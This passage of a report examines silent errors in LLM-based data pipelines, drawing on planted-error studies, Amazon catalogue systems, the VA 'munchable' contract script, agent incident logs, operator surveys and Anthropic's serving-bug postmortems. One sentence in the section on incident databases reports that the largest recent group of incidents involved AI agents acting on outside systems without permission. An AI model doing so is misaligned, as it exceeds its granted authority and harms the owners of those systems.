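The second term covers comments on which the label and the model are both wrong and therefore agree. If 90% of the labels are right, a perfect model scores 90%, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The label errors shrink the gap between the last two models from 5 points to 4.

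If the model's errors are not independent of the errors in the labels, its score can be too high. A hurried reader may miss the sarcasm in "Wonderful, it leaks again" and label it as praise. If the model makes the same mistake, its answer matches the label and counts as correct. Several readers might discover the mistake by discussing the comments they disagree on.

### Silent errors planted in e-commerce workflows

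Planting an error shows what happens after a step in a pipeline goes wrong. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with AI agents that answer e-commerce queries by calling software tools, using nine real workflows and inputs based on production logs. In one example, a tool describes the interests of a user who mostly watches local football videos. One of the videos mentions blockchain-based fan tokens, and after an update the tool returns "blockchain" instead of "local sports". The answer has the right format and no error message appears. If a marketing system made the same mistake, it would add the user to the audience for cryptocurrency adverts.

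The researchers chose 167 points in the workflows and created three versions of each. The tool returned a correct result in one version, failed openly in another, and returned a plausible but wrong result in the third. The versions were identical up to the tool's result, and the agent continued on its own from there. A run succeeded if another language model judged that the final answer resolved the original query.

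| Planted result | Success rate across ten models |
|---|---|
| Correct | 72–83% |
| Open failure | 51–56% |
| Silent error | 28–40% |

The agents identified a problem and tried to fix it for only 21–34% of the silent errors. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but its success rate fell from 76.5% with correct results to 40.3% with silent errors. Every model did better with open failures than with silent errors, by 21 points on average, even though the open failures gave no value at all.

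The agents could repair any of these errors by calling the same tool again, which would return the correct value. When they noticed a problem, they succeeded in 66% of the runs where they called the tool again and 39% of the runs where they didn't. Some agents got the correct value and still failed, for instance because they later replaced it with their own guess. When the researchers told three models to question every tool result before using it, the models noticed more errors and called the tools again more often, but their success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not rise.

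Some types of error were much harder to notice than others.

| Planted error | Noticed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 10% | 14% |
| Neighbouring category | 12% | 20% |
| Similar wording with a different meaning | 23% | 31% |
| Similar but wrong product or other entity | 26% | 51% |
| Wrong attribute in a profile | 27% | 48% |
| Number in the wrong range | 34% | 22% |

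Wrong categories may be hard to notice because they look odd only in context. "Blockchain", for example, looks like a normal interest unless one knows what the user watches. Wrong numbers were the easiest to notice and the most likely to be harmless. In one case, average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds led to the same result because both exceeded a 60-second threshold. A language model judged that 87% of all the planted errors would change the task's outcome.

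The experiment did not include outdated values, because the agents could not tell that a value was out of date. It also planted only one error per run, whereas a permanently broken tool would return the same wrong value when the agent called it again. In a pipeline that makes a single call per record, the model cannot go back and check.

### Planted errors in financial documents

A language model can also act as the checker. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, and asked models to find them. Some errors were obvious, such as the date "February 30", while others required comparing distant passages, such as text that reports growth of 10.9% and a table further down that gives 5.7%. GPT-4o generated the errors from examples written by experts, and five experts reviewed the results.

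The models date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. GPT-4o did best among the models, with an F1 of 48%, compared with 64% for people. The table breaks the results down by group of errors, because the totals don't show an important difference in behavior.

| Type of error | GPT-4o: recall | GPT-4o: precision | People: recall | People: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
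| General knowledge | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more of the errors than people did, but most of its reports were counted as wrong. Its recall may be inflated because it generated the errors itself. Its precision may be understated because a report counted as correct only if it also named the right type of error. Reporting a mistake that was already in the original document would also count as a false alarm.

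### Estimating the errors that remain

Planted errors also allow a company to estimate how many real errors its checks have missed. Suppose the retailer secretly changes 200 correct values in the catalogue and then runs its usual checks, which catch 150 of the planted errors and 900 real ones. The checks caught 75% of the planted errors. If they also caught 75% of the real ones, then

real errors in total = 900 / 0.75 = 1,200,

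and about 300 remain. With only 200 planted errors, the catch rate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 69% to 80%, which puts the number of remaining errors between roughly 220 and 410.

This interval leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is whether planted and real errors are equally easy to catch. If the checks caught only half of the real errors, 900 would remain instead of 300. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that such differences are realistic. Suppose a company plants only wrong numbers, and its agents notice 34% of them. Its real errors are 1,000 categories that are too broad or too narrow, and the agents notice 10% of those. The agents would notice 100 real errors, and the formula would put the total at about 290 instead of 1,000.

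Estimating each type of error separately reduces this problem. In the next table, the retailer planted 100 errors of each of two types, and the overall numbers are the same as before.

| Error | Planted | Planted, caught | Real, caught | Real, estimated total | Real, estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost decimal point | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Value from another product | 100 | 50 | 600 | 1,200 | 600 |
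| Both types together | 200 | 150 | 900 | 1,200 | 300 |

The estimate based on the combined numbers is half the true figure. The checks catch every lost decimal point, but values from other products are harder to catch, and they make up a larger share of the real errors than of the planted ones.

If the retailer knows the real mix of error types, it can reweight its test results to match. He et al. compared their planted errors with 187 errors in 50 real documents. General knowledge errors made up 54.5% of the real errors but 42.9% of the planted ones, while reasoning errors made up 17.8% of the real errors and 26.8% of the planted ones. GPT-4o's recall is 65% with the planted mix and would be about 68% with the real mix. This adjustment assumes that planted and real errors of the same type are equally hard to find.

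The estimate also depends on all 900 reported errors being real. If a person confirms only 360 of them, the estimated total falls to 480 and the estimated number missed to 120. This confirmation step would be essential for a checker with GPT-4o's precision.

Collections of real mistakes avoid the question of whether planted errors are realistic, but they contain only errors that have already been found. Wang and colleagues took their test cases for *FINAUDITING* from 4,545 error messages about company filings from 2020 to 2024. Fixed rules generated the messages, so the collection omits errors that such rules cannot detect. The test set covers only the nine most common types, which account for 60% of the messages.

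A planted error tests only the steps that come after the point where it is planted. If the retailer plants a wrong tank capacity in the finished database, it tests the final checks but not the text selection, the prompt or the parser. To test those earlier steps, the retailer can add a known capacity to the last bullet point of some test listings and see whether it reaches the database. Errors planted in the models' answers could not have revealed that Gun's text selection left out covenant levels.

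The retailer has to keep a list of every error it plants and restore the correct values before customers see the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on copies of the workflows and disabled the steps that would have written results to the company's live data.

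## Reports from pipelines in use and surveys of their operators

Reports from pipelines in use show which mistakes occur in practice, unlike tests with planted errors, which show how a pipeline handles mistakes chosen by an experimenter. However, the reports contain only what somebody noticed, measured and decided to publish.

### Two catalogue systems at Amazon

Vedula and colleagues describe an attribute pipeline that processes hundreds of millions of products in two marketplaces. They evaluated it on a catalogue of more than 30 million products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the extracted values for a sample of 20,000 products, and people checked 500. Both rated about 85% of the values as correct.

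The other 15% were not all errors. Besides the missed values (3.5%) and incorrect values (1.7%) mentioned earlier, the judge found no support in the listing for 4.6%, about half of which were reasonable inferences. Fewer than 2% broke a format rule. The judge could not decide on the remaining 3–4% because the catalogue text was too confused. Vedula and colleagues say they excluded these undecided values, but the published shares add up to about 100% only if they are included. Excluding them would raise accuracy to 88–89%.

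The pipeline's automatic checks would miss roughly four in five errors. They catch malformed JSON and wrong data types, which affect fewer than 2% of values, but not missed, incorrect and truly unsupported values, which come to about 7.5%. The pipeline's coverage of 99.997% doesn't reflect these errors, because it measures only the share of products that received some output. In a catalogue of 30 million products with 20 attributes each, an error rate of 7.5% would mean 45 million wrong or missing values.

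The human checkers compared each value with the text of the listing. If a seller advertises 15 bars for a machine that reaches only 9, "15 bars" counts as correct. The evaluation covered only English. Since the catalogue has a few thousand categories, a sample of 500 products contains less than one per category on average. The pipeline could fail on most products in a small category without much effect on the 85%.

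*Auto prompting without training labels* (Satyadharma, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that checks attributes already in the catalogue. For example, it should flag a jacket listed as "water-resistant" if the description says it protects the wearer in heavy downpours, because that would require a waterproof jacket.

An attribute can mean different things in different categories. For a walking stick, "base material" means the material of the tip. Without that definition, a model rejected the correct value, "rubber", because the description mentioned wood and a steel spike. Experts needed about five hours to write instructions for one category-attribute pair. Satyadharma and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write instructions for 12,046 pairs, starting from six examples written by people.

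To test the system, experts labelled 13,725 attribute values, of which 1,577 were incorrect. With the generated instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 90% of the incorrect values, and 92% of the values it flagged were incorrect. With a plain prompt, it found 69%, and 66% of the values it flagged were incorrect. This model is now old, so a current one might depend less on the generated instructions.

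The test has only about 1.1 labels per pair. That is enough to give a fair estimate of average performance, but if the instruction for the base material of walking sticks is wrong, only one label may be available to reveal the error. The 92% precision also depends on the share of values that are incorrect. In the test that share was 11.5%, and the results imply a false-positive rate of about 1%. If only 2% of the values in the full catalogue were incorrect, about 65% of the flags would be right. Wrong labels could also affect the results. The experts aimed for at least 98% accuracy, which allows up to about 275 wrong labels, more than twice the number of false alarms.

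Satyadharma and colleagues tested only two weaker Mixtral models in Spanish, German, Italian and French. The models found 19–31% of the incorrect values in those languages, compared with 53% and 69% in English.

The accuracy figures for the two Amazon systems are not comparable, partly because the two evaluations treat unsupported values differently. Suppose the catalogue gives a coffee maker a tank capacity of 67 oz, but the listing doesn't mention capacity. The judge used by Vedula and colleagues would count the value as unsupported. Satyadharma and colleagues would count it as correct, because nothing in the listing contradicts it.

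### Sorting conversations at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes a pipeline that sorts hundreds of millions of Bing chatbot conversations a week by topic, user expertise and satisfaction. When the engineers put ten conversations in each prompt, 15–20% of the labels from one classifier changed between repeated runs. They do not report the rate for one conversation per prompt, so it's unclear how much of the variation came from batching.

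The pipeline also repairs labels, for example by treating "created" as "create", and relabels answers that are not on the list. These repairs keep the database clean, but a company that doesn't log them can't see how often the model gave answers that were not on the list, which is a useful warning sign.

Before adopting a new model, the engineers run it on a small sample and compare the distribution of labels with a known baseline. As in the repeated screening runs, many labels can change while the totals stay stable. The distribution can also shift because the new model is more accurate, as Microsoft points out, so the engineers need reference labels to tell an improvement from a new error.

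### The Veterans Affairs contract script

Companies rarely publish the code and prompts behind a failure, but both are public for a script that screened contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for military veterans. Like a commercial pipeline, the script extracted values from long documents and then classified them.

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a review of the Department of Veterans Affairs' contracts within 30 days. The job of screening them went to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group. Lavingia had no experience in health care or government, according to ProPublica, a US investigative news organization. He started on March 17 and finished the first version of his screening script the next day, with help from AI.

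The script called an older OpenAI model twice for each contract. The first call extracted details such as the contract number, the supplier and the total value, and wrote "Not found" for anything missing. The second call classified the contract as "munchable" or not, using Lavingia's word for a contract the VA could cancel.

#### Truncated text

Both calls received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words by ProPublica's estimate. Lavingia said he had to use a model that the VA already had under contract. Other OpenAI models accepted more than 50 times as much text.

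The first pages of a contract contain mainly summary information, so the model often had to judge contracts without a description of the work. For example, its prompt included an instruction to flag contracts related to diversity programs, but it flagged very few on those grounds. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages are unlikely to mention such programs.

In one case, the first call returned "Not found" for every field, and the second call still labelled the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. None of the published criteria covers a contract with too little information.

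#### Vague criteria

The prompt protected "direct patient care" and targeted services that were "multiple layers removed from veterans care" or that VA employees could easily provide. It listed services that employees could supposedly take over, such as call centers, video production and event planning, but included no information on whether the VA had enough staff to do so. The model flagged internet service for VA offices on both grounds, and it flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA staff could do.

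Some of the instructions also conflicted. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of ProPublica's analysis, quotes passages from the prompts. They listed "healthcare technology management" as munchable but protected "maintenance of critical medical equipment", and a contract to maintain ceiling lifts could fit either description. The prompts also protected compliance audits, but the model flagged many of them as "soft services".

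A section of the prompt that clarified past errors worsened the model's bias toward flagging contracts. Every clarification was an instruction to flag more contracts, and none addressed a contract that the model had flagged by mistake. If a team revises a prompt only in response to missed cases, false positives are likely to increase with each revision.

#### 1,100 contracts at $34 million each

The script valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the model sometimes had an outdated version of a contract and sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. ProPublica does not trace the $34 million to a particular passage, but a figure in standard wording shared by many contracts would produce this pattern.

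A validator that checks one record at a time would probably accept $34 million, since it is a plausible value for a government contract. Counting how often each value occurs, which takes one short database query, would have made the error obvious, because $34 million would have ranked at or near the top with about 1,100 contracts.

Adding up the values would also have exposed the error. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts would be worth $37.4 billion. In March 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) put the total value of the department's nearly 90,000 contracts at more than $67 billion. About 1.2% of the contracts would therefore have made up more than half of the total value.

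Lavingia could also have looked up a few of the 1,100 contracts in USASpending, a public database of government spending. The script didn't need a language model to find the contracts' values, because it could have taken them all from that database.

A current model would probably extract the values more accurately and could process much longer contracts. Its answer on whether the VA had enough staff to take over a service would still be a guess.

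#### The role of human review

Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top. He and the VA say that ProPublica reported on this list, and that staff reviewed all of it before deciding which contracts to cancel. Lavingia also says that staff corrected the contract values that were wrong, which would mean that staff caught the most visible error.

It is less clear whether reviewers had enough time and information to catch the others. Before Lavingia arrived, employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract on an earlier list, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. ProPublica does not establish whether the same limits applied to the script's list. Many VA employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

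The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene sequencer used to develop cancer treatments. The overlap does not prove that the script caused the cancellations, because the VA had already announced 585 cancellations on March 5, almost two weeks before Lavingia started, and reviewers could have chosen some of the same contracts without the script. The script's error rate is unknown because ProPublica examined selected mistakes and did not label a random sample of contracts.

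### Audience counts that were 40% wrong

Data pipelines had silent failures before language models existed. Arun (2026), in *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran*, describes one at InMarket, an advertising data company where Arun worked as an engineer. The company's pipeline used conventional software to count the people in each audience segment, and clients used these counts to set their advertising budgets.

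An advertising network that supplied data renamed a field without notice. The pipeline used this field to match records from different sources, so many records no longer matched and dropped out of the counts. Every job still finished without an error. The counts were 40% wrong for 11 days, until a client noticed that its campaign was performing badly.

In another incident, a data feed stopped, but the storage folder for the day still existed. The monitoring checked only for the folder, so the pipeline processed an empty folder and reported success. Three days of data were missing before a client saw zeros on its dashboard.

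Arun writes that when a system handles billions of events, a 40% drop can be mistaken for normal variation for days. That depends on how much the counts usually vary. If their day-to-day standard deviation is 10%, a 40% drop is four standard deviations, and a simple alert would catch it. Arun's remedies include tracking the audience counts, checking the size of incoming files, and comparing field names with an agreed list before processing starts, which suggests that the main problem was a lack of monitoring.

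The same fault could affect the retailer's catalogue. If a supplier renames its "description" field, the prompt template may send the model a listing without a description. A conventional matching step would find no match and drop the record, but a language model may return a plausible answer anyway, as happened with the ceiling lifts.

### Twenty-two incidents in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives an unusually detailed history of silent failures in a system built on language models. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information, call models from eight providers, and send summaries by chat. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 additional checks. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that the automatic checks missed and sorted them into five classes.

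| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behavior of the computer or platform | 1 | A missing program on the live computer made working tools appear unavailable |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A parser read fields by line number, so when the model left out a line, the later fields all shifted |
| Errors hidden or stripped of their cause | 5 | A used-up quota appeared only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" for two days |
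| Errors turned into false content | 4 | A model reported a crisis that never happened |
| Missing operational steps and misleading diagnostics | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access |

The false crisis report began with an invalid character that cut a request short. The request returned an error message, which the script wrote to the same output channel as its results, so the message was stored among the notes for a daily summary. A model searching these notes for themes then produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models). The most important fix was to send error messages to a separate channel. A catalogue could have the same problem if a web scraper saved an error page as a product description.

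The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Simple coding mistakes usually showed up at the next run. The incidents that went unnoticed longest involved permissions, settings and connections between programs, which the tests did not cover. In the 60-day incident, the operating system also blocked some of the diagnostic tools, and their empty results looked normal.

Wu estimates that people discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing, for example, that a summary was shallow or had not arrived. This share may be high because Wu was an attentive user who set aside half an hour a week to inspect the output. In a pipeline that writes a million records to a database, nobody reads the answers unless the company arranges it, so similar failures could last longer.

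For 15 of the incidents, Wu asked whether the existing checks could have prevented them. None could have, although two might have given a partial warning. This result is mostly due to Wu's list leaving out failures that the checks had stopped, so it doesn't mean that the checks were useless. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again.

Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had helped to build the system and write the incident reports, and no independent reviewer took part. The list includes only failures discovered by the end of the study. Wu does not compare the number of incidents with the number of successful runs, so the study gives no failure rate.

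### What operators say about their checks

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers of AI agents between July and October 2025. They received 306 responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use, and also conducted 20 detailed case studies. Their best-known result is that 74% of the deployed systems "depend primarily on human evaluation".

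This figure comes from only 31 answers, which gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 86%. The question, in an optional second part of the survey, asked which methods "give you confidence your agentic/assistant system is consistently producing high quality outputs". Respondents could select several and did not have to say which they relied on most. The human methods included expert review, checking citations by hand, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, so the 74% doesn't mean that a person checks every output. On the same question, 52% selected methods that use a model, such as an LLM judge, and 42% selected fixed rules.

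In the case studies, 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. All the teams that used LLM judges combined them with human review. Some sent answers to experts when the judge gave a low confidence score, and also checked a random sample of answers with high scores, which can reveal errors that the scores miss.

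About 93% of the deployed systems in the survey mainly served people, and only about 8% served other software. The results are therefore little evidence about pipelines that write to a database, where no user is there to notice a strange answer.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) also found informal checking, in interviews with 19 people who worked on products based on language models, held between February and May 2025. Many relied on "vibe checks", reading some outputs and judging whether they seemed good. Even teams that collected systematic results often couldn't use them, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval of information or the model. Only one of the 19 worked mainly on classification, so this problem may be less common in data pipelines, where the steps are easier to separate. Gun's breakdown of the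 missing covenant levels shows that operators can trace a pipeline's losses if they store the result of each step.

van der Maden and colleagues also summarize a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. These figures describe one large company, and its teams probably had more resources for evaluation than most.

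Many deployed systems are used in finance, but few error rates from the field have been published. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 44% of 69 deployed systems were used in finance and banking, though a system could belong to several fields. Researchers from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo took part in the study, but its case studies are anonymous. No bank or payment company appears to have published an incident history like Wu's or an evaluation of a live extraction pipeline like Amazon's. The main public evidence on reliability in finance still comes from tests on company filings and simulated accounts.

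### Broad failure percentages

Surveys of companies about "AI failures" or "AI incidents" produce very different figures. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, cites a study by the standards organization BSI in which three in four businesses had an AI failure within a year, but gives neither the sample size nor the question's wording. *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (Economist Enterprise, 2026), supported by the data security company Rubrik, reports that 98% of organizations had experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident".

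Other surveys cover security incidents. Kroll (2026), a risk consultancy, found that 76% of organizations had a security incident involving AI within two years. Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports that about 30% had a major one within a year. The definition of an incident and the period covered can therefore determine whether a survey reports a minority or a large majority. None of these figures measures how many records a pipeline gets wrong.

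The failure rate a survey reports also depends on whether it counts companies or systems. If every company runs 50 AI systems, and each system has an independent 2.7% chance of failing during the year, about 75% of companies will have at least one failure, even though more than 97% of systems will have none. Companies can only report the failures they notice, so a company that never checks its systems' output may honestly report none.

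### Which cases become public

A company can choose which of its systems to describe, and a team whose pipeline gets 60% of values right has little reason to publish a paper about it. The survey of deployed agents has a similar bias, because it leaves out projects that companies abandoned as unreliable.

Disasters can also become public through insiders. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, a source gave a reporter internal VA documents and later helped the team obtain the code and some of its results. Lavingia had also posted a version of the code online. A retailer's employees are much less likely to contact a journalist about wrong tank capacities, so such errors are less likely to become public this way.

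Collections of incidents are also biased toward failures that attract attention. The AI Incident Database's entry *Custom LLM-based contract classifier ("Munchable" tool)* is based on published reports. According to Mills, the database added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, and the largest group involved AI agents that acted on outside systems without permission. Ordinary extraction errors are unlikely to attract enough attention for an entry.

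The rate of pipeline failures can't be calculated from published reports alone, because the share of failures among public cases depends on which companies publish and which failures journalists uncover. Suppose 1,000 companies run similar pipelines and 100 of them, or 10%, have a serious silent failure in a given year. If 45 of the companies without failures publish reports and journalists uncover two of the failures, about 4% of the public cases are failures. If only five companies without failures publish and journalists uncover ten failures, the share is 67%.

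## Faults and unannounced changes in the model service

A pipeline's error rate can change even when its owner has changed nothing, because the model's vendor keeps changing its own systems. If the retailer processes new listings every month with the same code, prompt and model name, each request still depends on several of the vendor's choices.

A router first sends the request to one of many servers, which may not all have the same configuration. The server puts the prompt into a chat template, which adds the markers the model was trained with. It then runs the model at a numerical precision that the vendor can lower to cut costs. If the request leaves out a setting, such as how much the model should reason before it answers, the vendor's default applies, and that default can change. The vendor can also redirect an old model name to a different model.

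Using a dated model name doesn't rule out all of these changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes replacing a model from changing the configuration behind a single dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In the second case, the vendor considers the model unchanged, but its answers may differ.

A fault in the model service can do more damage than rounding noise because it can cause systematic errors on records that the model would normally get right. Rounding noise mostly changes the model's answers on borderline records, and those changes tend to offset each other.

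### Silent errors in open-source serving programs

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, studied silent errors in the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. They searched public bug reports for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", and removed irrelevant reports by hand. This left 90 silent errors, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang. They analyzed the 70 that developers had closed, because the linked code changes showed how developers had resolved them.

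The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked normal but scored lower on standard benchmarks. Other errors produced nonsense, endless repetition, malformed JSON, or different answers in different configurations.

The causes were spread fairly evenly over the software.

| Cause | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Serving program | 30.6% | Logic errors in the program that handles requests and prepares work for the GPU |
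| Model implementation | 25.5% | Wrong model structure, parameters or chat template |
| Kernels | 24.5% | Faults in the small GPU programs that do the calculations |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | Rounding errors without any mistake in the logic |

These shares match 30, 25, 24 and 19 out of 98, so Gu and colleagues probably assigned more than one cause to some of the 70 errors.

A bug in vLLM cut the score of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. vLLM gave no error message or warning. Some of Gemma 3's layers can use only a limited window of the preceding text, while others can use all of it, but vLLM applied the window to every layer. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations before they found the cause.

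In one example, the model was asked for the price of a food order. It correctly calculated $15 for sandwiches, $3 for chips and $2 for cookies, but then added them as 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 and gave a final total of $100. The same model running in a reference program gave $29.

Some faults appear only in certain set-ups. Llama 4 lost accuracy when vLLM split the model across several GPUs, so a company that tested it on a single GPU would have missed the problem.

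To find the cause of such an error, developers often run the same input through a slower program that they trust and compare the intermediate results. Small differences are normal because both programs round. Gu and colleagues therefore use a ratio:

error ratio = distance of the tested program from the precise result / distance of the trusted program from the precise result

The tested and trusted programs both run at low precision, and the trusted program also runs at high precision to provide the precise result. A ratio near 1 means the tested program deviates no more than rounding would explain. In the paper's tests, 99% of correct components had ratios below 1.41, while faulty components had ratios from about 3 to more than 1,000.

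Their system uses language model agents to match the components of the two programs. On 17 known errors, it ranked the faulty component among its top three suspects in 80% of single attempts, at a cost of about $30 per error. It also diagnosed four open errors, and the developers confirmed all four. In one, vLLM left out the beginning-of-text marker, which lowered Gemma 3's accuracy on school mathematics questions.

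The method needs access to the model's intermediate results, which commercial vendors do not provide. A retailer that runs its own server can use a simpler version by sending a few hundred listings through both programs and comparing the answers.

The study doesn't show how often silent errors occur, because it includes only those that somebody noticed and reported. Commercial vendors may also use different software with different faults.

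### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is an unusually detailed account of faults in a commercial service. It describes three separate bugs that affected Claude models in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing, from August 5 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 |
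| Misconfigured servers, from August 25 | Very unlikely tokens sometimes got a high probability, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug, from August 25–26 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic over its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. The resulting errors would have been concentrated among some users.

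The risk also depended on where a customer bought access. On Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, about one ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own service. On Google's Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%.

Anthropic did not publish the share of misrouted requests that got a worse answer. Suppose the retailer's pipeline normally gets 2% of values wrong, but gets 12% wrong when a request goes to the wrong server. The overall error rate would rise to 2.08% if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and to 3.6% if 16% were. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the retailer would need about 240,000 independently checked values in the first case and about 700 in the second.

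#### How the most probable token disappeared

The compiler bug came from a mismatch in numerical precision. The model calculated the probabilities of the next token in a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for a chip) converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates.

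In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped a token at temperature zero. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. It had also been hiding a bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations.

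Unlike rounding noise, this bug could change an answer to which the model had given a high probability. If the model gives "Semi-Automatic" a probability of 97% and "Manual" 2%, but the bug removes "Semi-Automatic" from the list, the catalogue gets "Manual" or something even less likely.

The bug was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the result sometimes depended on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of speed.

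#### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements, but these "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025), partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a faulty line of code may notice and correct it, and so still pass the test. A pipeline that makes a single call per listing gives the model much less opportunity to recover.

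Privacy rules slowed the search for the three bugs by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different types of hardware, which made the complaints look random and contradictory. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to link them to that day's traffic change.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters that runs before new software goes live. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the commenter Mike Hearn, who objected that the published test for the compiler bug only prints its results, whereas a proper unit test (an automatic test of one small part of a program) would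 compare them with the right answer. Hearn also objected that Anthropic's remedies relied mainly on more evaluations of the models.

Silent faults also take longer to become public than visible ones. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened a public incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing fault began, and detailed user reports helped it find the bugs. In June 2026, about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed visibly. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that the company posted the first public notice six minutes after the failures began and fixed the problem within two hours.

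### Changes to a product that left the API alone

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, but this time the causes lay outside the model service. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The changes did not affect the API, through which other companies' software calls the models.

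In the first change, on March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic announced the change in the product and made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7.

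The second was a bug in how Claude Code deleted the model's older reasoning. It was supposed to do this once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. From March 26 to April 10, it instead deleted the reasoning at every later turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had taken earlier steps. The bug passed human and automatic code reviews and several kinds of tests. An unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions the engineers used for testing.

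The third change was to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product sends with each request. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task needed more, at most 100 words in the final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Later, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3%. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

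A catalogue pipeline that called the API directly would have avoided all three problems. One built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, might not have, because the changes affected that toolkit too. A company can protect itself against changed defaults by specifying every setting the service lets it control, but this doesn't protect it against changes to the instructions and code that the vendor adds.

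### Detecting changes through token probabilities

Customers can't inspect a vendor's servers, but they can send the same requests regularly and look for changes in the answers. Some older methods try to identify which model is answering. One of these, LLMmap, distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight carefully written queries, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. Such methods work well for recognizing a replaced model, but they tend to average out the small differences that would reveal a change in the same model's configuration.

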